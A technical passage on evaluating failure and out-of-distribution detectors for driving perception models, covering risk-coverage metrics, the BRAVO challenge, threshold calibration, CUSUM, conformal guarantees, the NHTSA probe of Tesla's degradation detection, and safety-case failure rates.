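Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average gives too much weight to errors that the detector rates as most normal. They replace selective risk with "generalized risk", which divides the accepted errors by *all* n images and so equals residual hazard. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, is therefore the average residual hazard over all coverages.

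Suppose a model gets two of five images wrong. Detector C ranks one of these images as the most normal of the five and the other as the most abnormal. Detector D ranks them second and third.

| Images accepted | C: newly accepted output | C: selective risk | C: residual hazard | D: newly accepted output | D: selective risk | D: residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.20 | Right | 0.00 | 0.00 |
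| 2 | Right | 0.50 | 0.20 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Right | 0.33 | 0.20 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Right | 0.25 | 0.20 | Right | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | Right | 0.40 | 0.40 |

AURC is 0.497 for C and 0.413 for D, so it prefers D. Yet C ranks errors better. Of the six pairs of one wrong and one right output, C gives the wrong output the higher abnormality score in three, and D in only two. AUGRC is 0.20 for C and 0.24 for D, so it prefers C. (These are areas under a curve that starts at zero coverage and joins the points with straight lines. A plain average of the residual hazards would add 0.04 to both.)

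The two measures disagree because they penalize ranking errors as "normal" differently. Moving an error one place towards "normal" always raises AUGRC by 0.04, but it raises AURC by 0.05 if the error moves from fifth place to fourth and by 0.20 if it moves from second to first.

AUGRC also follows directly from the model's accuracy a and the AUROC for separating errors from correct outputs:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

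For C, this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.20. The last term is the value a perfect detector would get, and it depends only on the model.

AURC punishes confident errors severely, which a safety engineer might welcome. However, in a CIFAR-10 example that Traub and colleagues examined, many of the most confident "errors" were ambiguous or wrongly labelled pictures, so AURC was partly measuring label quality. Corrupted images may pose the same problem, since the original label may no longer fit when the corruption is severe.

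The choice of measure can change which detector ranks first. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, and on five of them the top three changed when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. In *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), both measures led to the same conclusions, so the choice probably matters most when detectors perform similarly.

The code used to compute AURC also affects the result. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found code that orders images with equal scores arbitrarily, which adds noise when many images tie. Other code lets the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage the detector can produce, which favours detectors that give many images the same highest confidence. With a yes-or-no detector, nearly all images tie, so the evaluator should report the three measures and leave out the curve.

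### Risk and coverage on driving datasets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) applied risk–coverage curves to individual pixels in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. For three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, they used a Mahalanobis score, computed from the network's class probabilities for each pixel, to decide which pixels to reject. Their example requirements were a risk of at most 15% and acceptance of at least half the pixels.

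Their risk is one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions, not the share of wrong pixels. If a network finds 90 of a car's 100 pixels and wrongly labels 10 others as car, the two regions share 90 of the 110 pixels they cover together, so the overlap is about 0.82 and the risk is about 0.18.

| Test images | Overlap, PSPNet / DeepLab | AUROC, PSPNet / DeepLab | Pixels accepted at 15% risk, PSPNet / DeepLab |
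|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 82% / 81% | 0.89 / 0.88 | 99.2% / 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation | 73% / 75% | 0.76 / 0.79 | 86.2% / 93.5% |
| A2D2 (southern Germany) | 59% / 69% | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.3% / 42.7% |
| BDD100K, US images | 47% / 57% | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.1% / 0.6% |

The DeepLab figures are for the larger ResNet-101 backbone. On familiar streets, rejecting about 1% of pixels is enough to meet the risk limit. On the US images, the network makes far more errors and the detector is worse at finding them, so almost all pixels are rejected. PSPNet has slightly better overlap on Cityscapes, but DeepLab does better on every unfamiliar dataset, so choosing the network on Cityscapes alone would have produced the worse system for those datasets.

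For PSPNet, the risk on several datasets rose as the threshold became stricter, which means the detector was rejecting mostly correct pixels. Henriksson and colleagues suggest adding a requirement that risk fall as rejection becomes stricter. A residual-hazard curve would not reveal the problem, because accepting fewer images can never increase the number of accepted errors. Selective risk is therefore worth plotting even when AUGRC provides the summary.

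The results are probably optimistic because the team spread 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each image, which they acknowledge a car couldn't do while driving. The datasets also differ in cameras and labelling rules, so some of the measured risk may come from mismatched labels. The method's main attraction is the form of its result, which Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, presents as a way for safety engineers to set requirements for a neural network in terms they already use.

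### Scoring errors and unknown objects together

The BRAVO challenge, a competition for segmentation networks, combines both kinds of test. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe six sets of images. They include real fog, night, rain and snow, Cityscapes scenes with synthetic raindrops or lens flare, and scenes with real or synthetic unknown objects. Each entry supplies a label and a confidence for every pixel and receives two scores:

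- The semantic score covers the accuracy of the labels and whether low confidence identifies the wrong ones. It leaves out pixels hidden by an unknown object or by the brightest part of a flare.
- The OOD score measures whether confidence is low on the pixels of unknown objects.

BRAVO therefore scores confidence on a rainy street against the network's errors and gives no credit for flagging the rain itself. The final index is the harmonic mean of the semantic score S and the unknown-object score O, 2SO/(S + O), which is lower than their ordinary average when the two differ. One entry with 66.3 for semantics and 22.5 for unknown objects got an index of 33.6, although its ordinary average would be 44.4.

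Across nearly 100 submissions, the correlation between the two scores was −0.05, so a network's skill at finding unknown objects did not predict how well it coped with bad conditions or recognised its own mistakes. For example, *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) reports a precision–recall score of 89.7 on BRAVO's unknown objects, against 68.7 for an earlier design, but we can't tell from this score alone whether the network's confidence is reliable in rain.

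In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) showed how far the two abilities can diverge within a single network. They attached two different output stages to the same version of the foundation model DINOv2.

| Output stage | Label accuracy (mean overlap) | Finding its own errors (AUPR-Error) | OOD score | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear layer | 77.6 | 39.3 | 83.4 | 76.1 |
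| Mask2Former | 78.2 | 23.2 | 92.1 | 64.5 |

AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting misclassified pixels. Mask2Former labeled pixels slightly more accurately and was much better at finding unknown objects, but much worse at finding its own errors. A team that needs to find debris on the road might prefer it despite its lower index. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) continued the competition and added a track for networks trained on synthetic data.

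### Why a weaker model can flatter the detector

Kerssies and colleagues also compared DINOv2 networks of different sizes with the same linear output stage and the same confidence score.

| Network | Label accuracy (mean overlap) | AUPR-Error | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.5 | 45.1 | 91.8 |
| Base | 71.7 | 43.3 | 92.3 |
| Large | 75.9 | 41.2 | 92.3 |
| Giant | 77.6 | 39.3 | 92.3 |

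As the networks improve, AUPR-Error falls, which makes the detector look worse, but AUROC hardly changes. Kerssies and colleagues suggest that this may simply be because accurate networks make fewer errors, which makes each one harder to find. A lower error rate alone can reduce the share of alarms that fall on errors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs, whatever the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 30% of the time, 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07) = 77% of the alarms fall on errors. If it is wrong 10% of the time, only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09) = 47% do.

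Safety gain has the same weakness, because it can't exceed the model's error rate. The image-statistics detector's highest safety gain in the runway experiment, 0.816, came under strong noise, where the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images. AUROC doesn't depend directly on the error rate, but it can still be higher for a weak model whose errors are easy to spot.

The system's safety depends on the errors that get past both components. In this invented example, each model has its own detector:

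| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 40% |
| Safety gain | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Residual hazard | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Availability cost | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The stronger model and its detector together let fewer errors through and deliver more usable outputs, even though the weaker model's detector scores much better on safety gain and the share of errors caught. Evaluators should therefore compare model-detector pairs by residual hazard and correct outputs accepted. Comparing detectors alone requires keeping the perception model fixed. This may not be possible if a detector requires special training that changes the model, in which case only the pairs can be compared.

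AUGRC takes both components into account, which helps when choosing a system but can obscure the detector's own contribution. In Traub and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline's AUGRC rose from 0.005 on clean images to 0.068 on corrupted ones. Across the 13 scores, AUGRC on corrupted images ranged only from about 0.060 to 0.071, so corruption affected it far more than the choice of detector did.

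### Some errors are more dangerous than others

All these scores count every wrong frame equally. In the runway experiment, a box with an overlap of 0.69 is as much an error as a missed runway. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues give a similar example with road signs, where reading a 30 limit as 20 is less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 frames. Five are missed pedestrians in the car's path, each with a danger weight of 1, and 95 are mislabelled parked cars, each with a weight of 0.01. One detector catches all the parked-car errors and none of the pedestrian errors. Another catches all five pedestrian errors and 45 of the parked-car errors. The first detector has the higher safety gain when all errors count equally, 0.095 against 0.050. Weighted by danger, the errors total 5 + 0.95 = 5.95. The first detector removes 0.95 of that total,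 or 16%, and the second removes 5.45, or 92%.

Better averaging over thresholds doesn't solve this. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though the errors they let through differ in severity. The proof extends to any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong outputs, including AUGRC when every error counts equally. Traub and colleagues' definition of AUGRC also allows graded errors, but someone still has to decide how severe each error is.

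The general form of the three measures can include danger. It uses a safety return R_S, which scores how safely things turn out after an output, and a mission return R_M, which scores progress towards the destination:

safety gain = average of [R_S(with detector) − R_S(without detector)]

residual hazard = average of [R_S(perfect model) − R_S(with detector)]

availability cost = average of [R_M(without detector) − R_M(with detector)]

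Guerin and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. In 53 drives with various image corruptions, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and any alarm from the detector stopped the car. They scored the same detector both by frames and by accidents.

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

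The detector caught three quarters of the errors when they were counted per frame, with little loss of availability. In the driving simulation, it prevented only about four of roughly eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The exact figures depend on the simulation's rules, under which the car stopped instantly and one alarm ended the drive. The share of accidents prevented is also very uncertain because there were so few. Even so, a small loss of availability per frame clearly doesn't guarantee that the car can complete its journey.

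An alarm can also make matters worse. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and if the detector rejected every candidate, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The detector removed 80.5% of the hazard when it judged sites separately, but only about a third when the team scored the site where the drone came down (safety gain 0.108, residual hazard 0.212). In some cases the gain was negative, because the detector had rejected a safe site and left the drone with a worse option. A safety gain calculated by counting wrong frames can never be negative, because that method assumes every rejection is safe.

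*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends evaluating detectors within the system they belong to, and describes studies that replay the same scenarios with and without the detector. Such replays require a simulator and a model of how the vehicle responds to alarms, which many people evaluating a single component won't have. For each error, they can at least record the object's type, its distance and whether it is in the vehicle's path, and report the residual hazard separately for errors that could cause a collision.

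## Setting the threshold and measuring alarms over time

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost all change with the threshold, so an engineer has to choose one before the vehicle goes on the road. AUROC doesn't help with this choice because it depends only on the order of the scores. FPR95 uses a threshold, but under the first of its two definitions, that threshold is set from the abnormal test images. In the Foggy Cityscapes test by Schmidt and colleagues, the same detector therefore had a much lower threshold for the lightest fog than for the densest. To use either threshold in a car, the engineer would need to know in advance which fog the car will encounter and have labelled images of it. The engineer would have no such images for a lens fault that nobody listed.

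### A threshold from clean data

Clean images are available before deployment, so the practical procedure starts with them:

1. Decide how many false alarms per hour the vehicle can tolerate, and convert this into a rate per frame.
2. Collect clean validation frames that played no part in training, from the same camera and image processing as the finished vehicle, covering every condition in the ODD.
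3. Sort their scores. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 2,000 frames, the threshold goes between the 100th and 101st highest scores.
4. Freeze the threshold before running any corrupted image.
5. Check the false-alarm rate on clean drives that the threshold has not seen.
6. Measure the share of frames missed for each corruption at each severity.

If clean scores follow a bell curve and a corruption shifts the curve towards higher scores without changing its width, the miss rate depends on the size of the shift and the chosen false-alarm rate.

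| Shift, in standard deviations | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 56% | 80% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% | 25% | 54% |

This detector misses more than half of the corrupted frames at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, despite its high AUROC of 0.98.

A strict false-alarm target also requires a lot of clean data. With 2,000 validation frames and a target of 0.1%, the two highest-scoring frames determine the threshold. If both come from the same tunnel, the threshold mostly reflects conditions in that tunnel.

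### When the clean scores move

The threshold stays correct only while clean frames score as they did in validation. Suppose a replacement camera is slightly noisier and raises every score by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 5% false alarms now produces 12.6%, and the manufacturer will find out when drivers complain.

A camera that smooths its images more strongly might lower every score by the same amount. False alarms would then fall to 1.6%, but misses on the strongest corruption in the table would rise from 9% to 20%. This change is more dangerous because misses go unreported.

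Seasonal changes such as low sun, bare trees or snow beside the road can have similar effects. A change of country can be far worse, as it was for Keser and colleagues' detector on Indian street scenes.

Recalibrating with recent frames from the vehicle can help, but it can also hide gradual degradation. If dirt builds up on the lens over two months and the car resets its threshold every week, each new threshold treats that week's dirt as normal. It is safer to recalibrate only with frames that somebody has checked, and to keep the original clean set as a fixed reference. The evaluator can also record the median clean score for each camera model and season, which shows a shift before it is obvious from the alarm rate.

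### False alarms per hour and base rates

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flags 1,800 clean frames an hour, or one every two seconds. Limiting it to one false alarm an hour would require a per-frame rate of 1/36,000, or about 0.003%.

Whether an alarm deserves a response also depends on how common abnormal frames are. If a share π of all frames is abnormal, and the detector catches a share d of those and flags a share f of the normal ones, then

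share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With d = 95% and f = 5%, the results are:

| Abnormal frames | Correctly flagged per hour | Falsely flagged per hour | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test set | 17,100 | 900 | 95% |
| 10% | 3,420 | 1,620 | 68% |
| 1% | 342 | 1,782 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 34 | 1,798 | 2% |

A test set with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images greatly overstates the share of alarms that will be correct when abnormal frames are rare. If 0.1% of frames are abnormal, a detector with a 95% detection rate needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

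The base rate also varies. On a November morning in a river valley, 30% of frames may be foggy, and then 89% of the same detector's alarms are correct. The alarm could therefore be worth obeying in November even if a driver learned to ignore it in July.

False alarms have physical consequences if the vehicle responds by braking. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) lists unnecessary "phantom" braking among the results of false positives in perception. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration spent four years examining unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That case was about braking in general, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous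 a corruption detector's false alarms would be.

### What single-image tests leave out

The calculations so far treat frames as independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses one frame of a fog bank will probably miss the next nine as well. For a detector that misses 5% of foggy frames, assuming independence would put the chance of missing all ten frames in a second of fog at 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, which is far too low.

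False alarms also come in runs, which makes it less effective to require three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If frames were independent and the false-alarm rate were 5%, this rule would leave only about four false alarms an hour. But suppose that after one falsely flagged frame, the next is also flagged 80% of the time. The overall rate is still 5%, but there are about 360 runs of flagged frames an hour, and 64% of them last at least three frames. The rule then leaves about 230 false alarms an hour, more than 50 times as many as with independent frames.

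The evaluator should therefore count alarm episodes as well as flagged frames. A simple convention is to merge flagged frames less than two seconds apart into one episode. The 1,800 flagged frames might be hundreds of very short episodes or six episodes of 30 seconds each, and these two problems need different fixes.

Adding corruption in software can make a detector's errors more independent from frame to frame than they would be on the road. This happens if the program draws a new random fog pattern for every frame, because the fog then flickers in a way that real fog doesn't. The fog pattern should move with the scene. Some faults, such as a stuck pixel or a mud splash, should stay in the same place in the image.

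Real fog builds up gradually, but a test at severity 3 stays at that severity throughout. To test the build-up, the evaluator can make sequences in which the fog thickens over 5, 20 and 60 seconds, and mark the moment when it becomes thick enough that an alarm is correct. The detection delay is the time from that moment to the alarm.

The percentage of frames a detector flags doesn't show whether its alarm came in time. Suppose a car drives through fog for 60 seconds, a stopped truck appears at the eighth second, and the detector flags every frame from the 12th second onwards. The detector has flagged 80% of the foggy frames, but its first alarm comes four seconds after the truck appears, too late to prevent a crash.

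### How early the alarm has to come

Vassilev and colleagues use a stopping-distance formula that can turn this into a requirement. For a speed s in kilometres per hour, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f,

stopping distance in metres = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance for a comfortable stop. At 30 mph (48.29 km/h) and a one-second reaction time, the result is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

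The detector's delay adds to the reaction time. At 100 km/h on the same wet road, the formula gives a stopping distance of 188 metres with an instant alarm and 243 metres if the detector takes two seconds. An ODD that requires 200 metres of visibility would be too permissive at this speed, since the driver could not stop in time for an obstacle that emerges from the fog. Either the speed limit in fog has to fall or the alarm has to sound while visibility is above 243 metres.

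One second may also be too short for a driver who has been watching a car steer itself. Vassilev and colleagues put human reaction times at 0.5 to 2 seconds, but report that reaction times in an automated vehicle can reach 8 seconds when the system disengages. At 30 mph, a car covers 107 metres in 8 seconds.

### Smoothing the scores

Averaging over time reduces false alarms because random variation partly cancels out, while the effect of fog remains. The usual method is an exponentially weighted average of the scores s_t:

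m_t = λ·s_t + (1 − λ)·m_{t−1}

With λ = 0.1, each new frame contributes a tenth of the average. If the frames were independent, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of clean scores to 23% of its original value, so the engineer could use a much lower threshold. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation fades steadily as frames get further apart, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to 57%.

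Averaging delays the alarm. When fog appears suddenly, the average reflects 65% of the change after 10 frames and 90% after 22 frames, or 2.2 seconds. A smaller λ makes the average steadier but delays the alarm further.

### Cumulative-sum detection

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is designed to detect a small but lasting change quickly. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for monitoring production in factories. Applied to a camera, it works as follows:

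1. Subtract the mean of the clean scores from each new score and divide by their standard deviation. Call the result z_t.
2. Subtract an allowance k, so that ordinary frames count slightly below zero on average.
3. Add the remainder to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative: C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k).
4. Raise an alarm when C_t reaches a limit h.

For normally distributed scores, the best allowance is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect. If the mean is 0 without the shift and δ with it, the log-likelihood ratio of shift to no shift for a score z is δ(z − δ/2), so a score is evidence of a change only if it exceeds δ/2.

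Here is a short example with k = 0.5 and h = 4, in which haze starts to build up at frame 5.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The alarm sounds at frame 9. No single score reaches 2.33, which would be the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on single frames.

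The choice of h sets the trade between delay and false alarms. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of frames until an alarm when the scores have shifted by δ:

N = (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

Setting δ to zero gives the average time between false alarms. With k = 0.5, independent frames and 10 frames a second, the figures are:

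| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Average delay, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 seconds | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |
| 8 | 32 minutes | 1.6 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 3.9 hours | 2.0 s | 0.4 s |
| 12 | 29 hours | 2.4 s | 0.5 s |

Raising h increases the detection delay linearly but the time between false alarms exponentially. To limit false alarms to one every 3.9 hours, a threshold on single frames would have to be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. It would then take about four minutes to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with two seconds for CUSUM.

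Gradual fog takes longer to detect. If it raises the average score by 0.1 standard deviations per second, the total barely grows for the first five seconds, until the shift exceeds k. Without random variation, the total would then take another 4.5 seconds to reach h = 10. At 100 km/h, the car travels 264 metres in those 9.5 seconds.

The same sensitivity makes CUSUM prone to false alarms from harmless changes. One second under a bridge, with scores averaging 1.5 standard deviations above normal, adds 10 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 10 to the total, which is enough for an alarm at h = 10. The camera replacement described earlier is worse because it raises every clean score by 0.5. This cancels the allowance and cuts the average time between false alarms from 3.9 hours to 12 seconds.

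Since real frames aren't independent, the table is useful for choosing a starting value for h but not for predicting the alarm rate on the road. The engineer should play back hours of clean driving, count the alarms and adjust h. The vehicle also needs a rule for ending an alarm, such as waiting until the scores have stayed low for several seconds, so that the warning doesn't switch on and off in patchy fog.

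### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration adds a small correction to the threshold procedure and provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. Given n clean calibration scores and a target false-alarm rate α, the engineer uses the score with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counted from the lowest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The detector flags a frame whose score exceeds this value. With 999 calibration scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score.

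If the calibration frames and the new frame are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. Only 50 of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. By the same formula, a stricter target of one false alarm per 36,000 frames requires at least 35,999 exchangeable calibration frames.

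The guarantee covers clean frames only. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it perfectly and would catch 5% of the fog. It also has limits on clean frames:

- It is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 independent scores, the true rate for one frozen threshold usually lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%.
- It is an average over conditions. If 80% of driving is by day, a detector with 2% false alarms by day and 17% by night meets a 5% target. Calibrating day and night separately avoids this.
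- It lapses when new clean frames stop being exchangeable with the old ones, as happens with a new camera, season or country.

Frames from ordinary video are not exchangeable, because 999 frames from ten drives resemble each other more than they resemble a frame from an eleventh drive. One solution is to calibrate on whole drives. Suppose an engineer has 99 clean one-hour drives and records the highest CUSUM total in each. If the threshold h is set to the 95th lowest of these 99 values and the detector raises an alarm only when the total exceeds h, the chance that a new clean hour contains any false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even when frames within a drive are similar, but it still requires the drives to be exchangeable, so calibrating on 99 summer drives provides no guarantee for January.

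Some versions adjust the threshold continuously to hold the long-run alarm rate at its target. They suit gradual changes of season, but during hours of fog, the detector could keep raising its threshold until it classified the fog as normal.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The most prominent public case involving such a detector concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires driver supervision. Tesla introduced a degradation detection system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. The system is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

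NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, that the agency opened in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of the crashes, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes with missing or late alerts, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead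 or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented them, because an earlier alarm helps only if the driver has time to act on it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also notes that Tesla announced in April 2025 that direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare. Fog and dust are a different problem because they block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

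A miss rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes alone. Investigators know of these drives because they ended in a crash, and the public documents don't show how often the system warned drivers in time or raised a false alarm. NHTSA also believes such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

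NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks for much of the missing information. For each condition and severity in which the system recognises reduced visibility and hands control back to the driver, Tesla has to provide the time:

- from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
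- from first detection to any alert to the driver
- from the alert to disengagement

Measuring the delay before detection separately from the delay between detection and alert helps locate the fault. A long delay before detection suggests a problem with the detector or its threshold, while a long delay after it suggests a problem with the smoothing or the warning logic. For each crash, the agency also wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

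In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for the detection system's thresholds, its counts of true and false positives and negatives, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce false detections and the braking they cause. Another question is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying without changing the detector's test scores, but a driver may take longer to notice it.

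Tesla says the driver remains responsible. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of its owner's manual, warns that rain, snow, direct sun or fog can significantly degrade performance and requires "a fully attentive driver". The company has repeatedly said that the system cannot drive itself, according to Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the cameras have limits, but a less persuasive defence of a late warning, because a driver who sees fog still can't tell whether it is degrading the software's performance. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain public statements that seem to conflict with this position, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

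The technical evidence may remain confidential. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that releasing marked parts of its first response would help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response was entirely confidential.

The latest public filing, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), is dated 6 August. It gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes and false-alarm trade-offs. The answers about time intervals were still due on 12 August. As of 6 August, NHTSA had not sought a recall. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters in March that it must carry out an engineering analysis first. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives the usual length of that stage as up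 to 18 months, which would run to September 2027.

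## Turning test results into a safety argument

With a frozen threshold, an evaluator can measure how often the perception model errs in each condition and how often the detector misses those errors. But whoever approves the vehicle needs to know how often, in actual use, the model will err, the detector will miss the error and harm will be possible. That rate belongs in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as a structured chain of arguments backed by documented evidence.

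### The failure rate in actual use

For each condition c, let π_c be the share of driving time spent in it, e_c the model's error rate there, and m_c the share of those errors that the detector misses. The rate of undetected errors is then

λ = Σ_c π_c · e_c · m_c

The shares π_c form the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in actual use. The result is the residual hazard from the earlier sections, weighted by real driving instead of by the make-up of the test set. Here is an example with invented figures:

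| Condition | Share of time | Error rate | Miss rate given an error | Undetected errors per frame | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.000485 | 26% |
| Fog | 2% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.000200 | 11% |
| Glare | 1% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.001200 | 64% |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.001885 | |

Glare is present 1% of the time and causes 64% of the undetected errors. Catching every remaining error in fog would reduce the total no more than lowering the miss rate in glare from 0.6 to 0.5. Without a detector the total would be 0.00397, so this detector catches slightly more than half of the errors.

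A test set with equal numbers of clear, foggy and glare images gives each condition a weight of one third, so the total is 0.0435, about 23 times the rate in actual use.

If the detector rejects 5% of correct outputs in clear weather, 60% in fog and 30% in glare, it raises false alarms on 6.2% of all frames, and 78% of those false alarms occur in clear weather. Engineers should therefore work on clear frames to reduce false alarms and on glare to reduce undetected errors.

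Which detector is better can also depend on the profile. Suppose detector A is the one in the table, and detector B has the same miss rate in clear weather but misses 0.6 of the errors in fog and 0.2 in glare.

| Undetected errors per frame | Ordinary profile (97% clear, 2% fog, 1% glare) | Foggy coast (89%, 10%, 1%) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.0019 | 0.0026 | 0.0435 |
| Detector B | 0.0015 | 0.0038 | 0.0235 |

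B is better wherever fog is less than four times as common as glare. A is better on the foggy coast, but an evaluator who used equal weights would have chosen B.

Not every undetected error can cause harm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes work on an obstacle-detection model whose errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. To account for this, each term in the sum can be multiplied by h_c, the share of undetected errors in that condition that could lead to harm. The table sets h_c to 1, which is cautious. Using one average value for all conditions is riskier. If 1% of undetected errors are dangerous in clear weather and fog but 5% are in glare, then glare accounts for 90% of the danger.

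### Uncertain frequencies and missing terms

Rare conditions can account for most of the total, and their frequencies are the hardest to measure. Suppose the 1% for glare comes from four 15-minute episodes in 100 hours of recorded driving. If such episodes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 1.1 to 10.2 episodes per 100 hours. The total rate could then lie between 0.0010 and 0.0037. To narrow this range, the manufacturer needs more driving logs, or outside records such as weather data and the position of the sun, rather than more test images of glare.

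The sum omits any conditions that nobody listed, which amounts to assuming that they never cause an undetected error. Hodge and colleagues consider this an open problem in safety assurance, because engineers have to estimate both how often a system will leave its design conditions and how it will perform there.

One cautious approach is to add a term u for the fraction of time spent in unlisted conditions, and to assume that the model is always wrong there and the detector never raises an alarm. If u is 0.1%, this adds 0.001 to the total, more than half of everything in the table. Tests on held-out families of corruptions can justify a milder assumption. With an error rate of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.8, the same 0.1% adds only 0.0004. The value of u is still a judgment, and a safety case should state it so that a reviewer can dispute it.

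### Failures with a common cause

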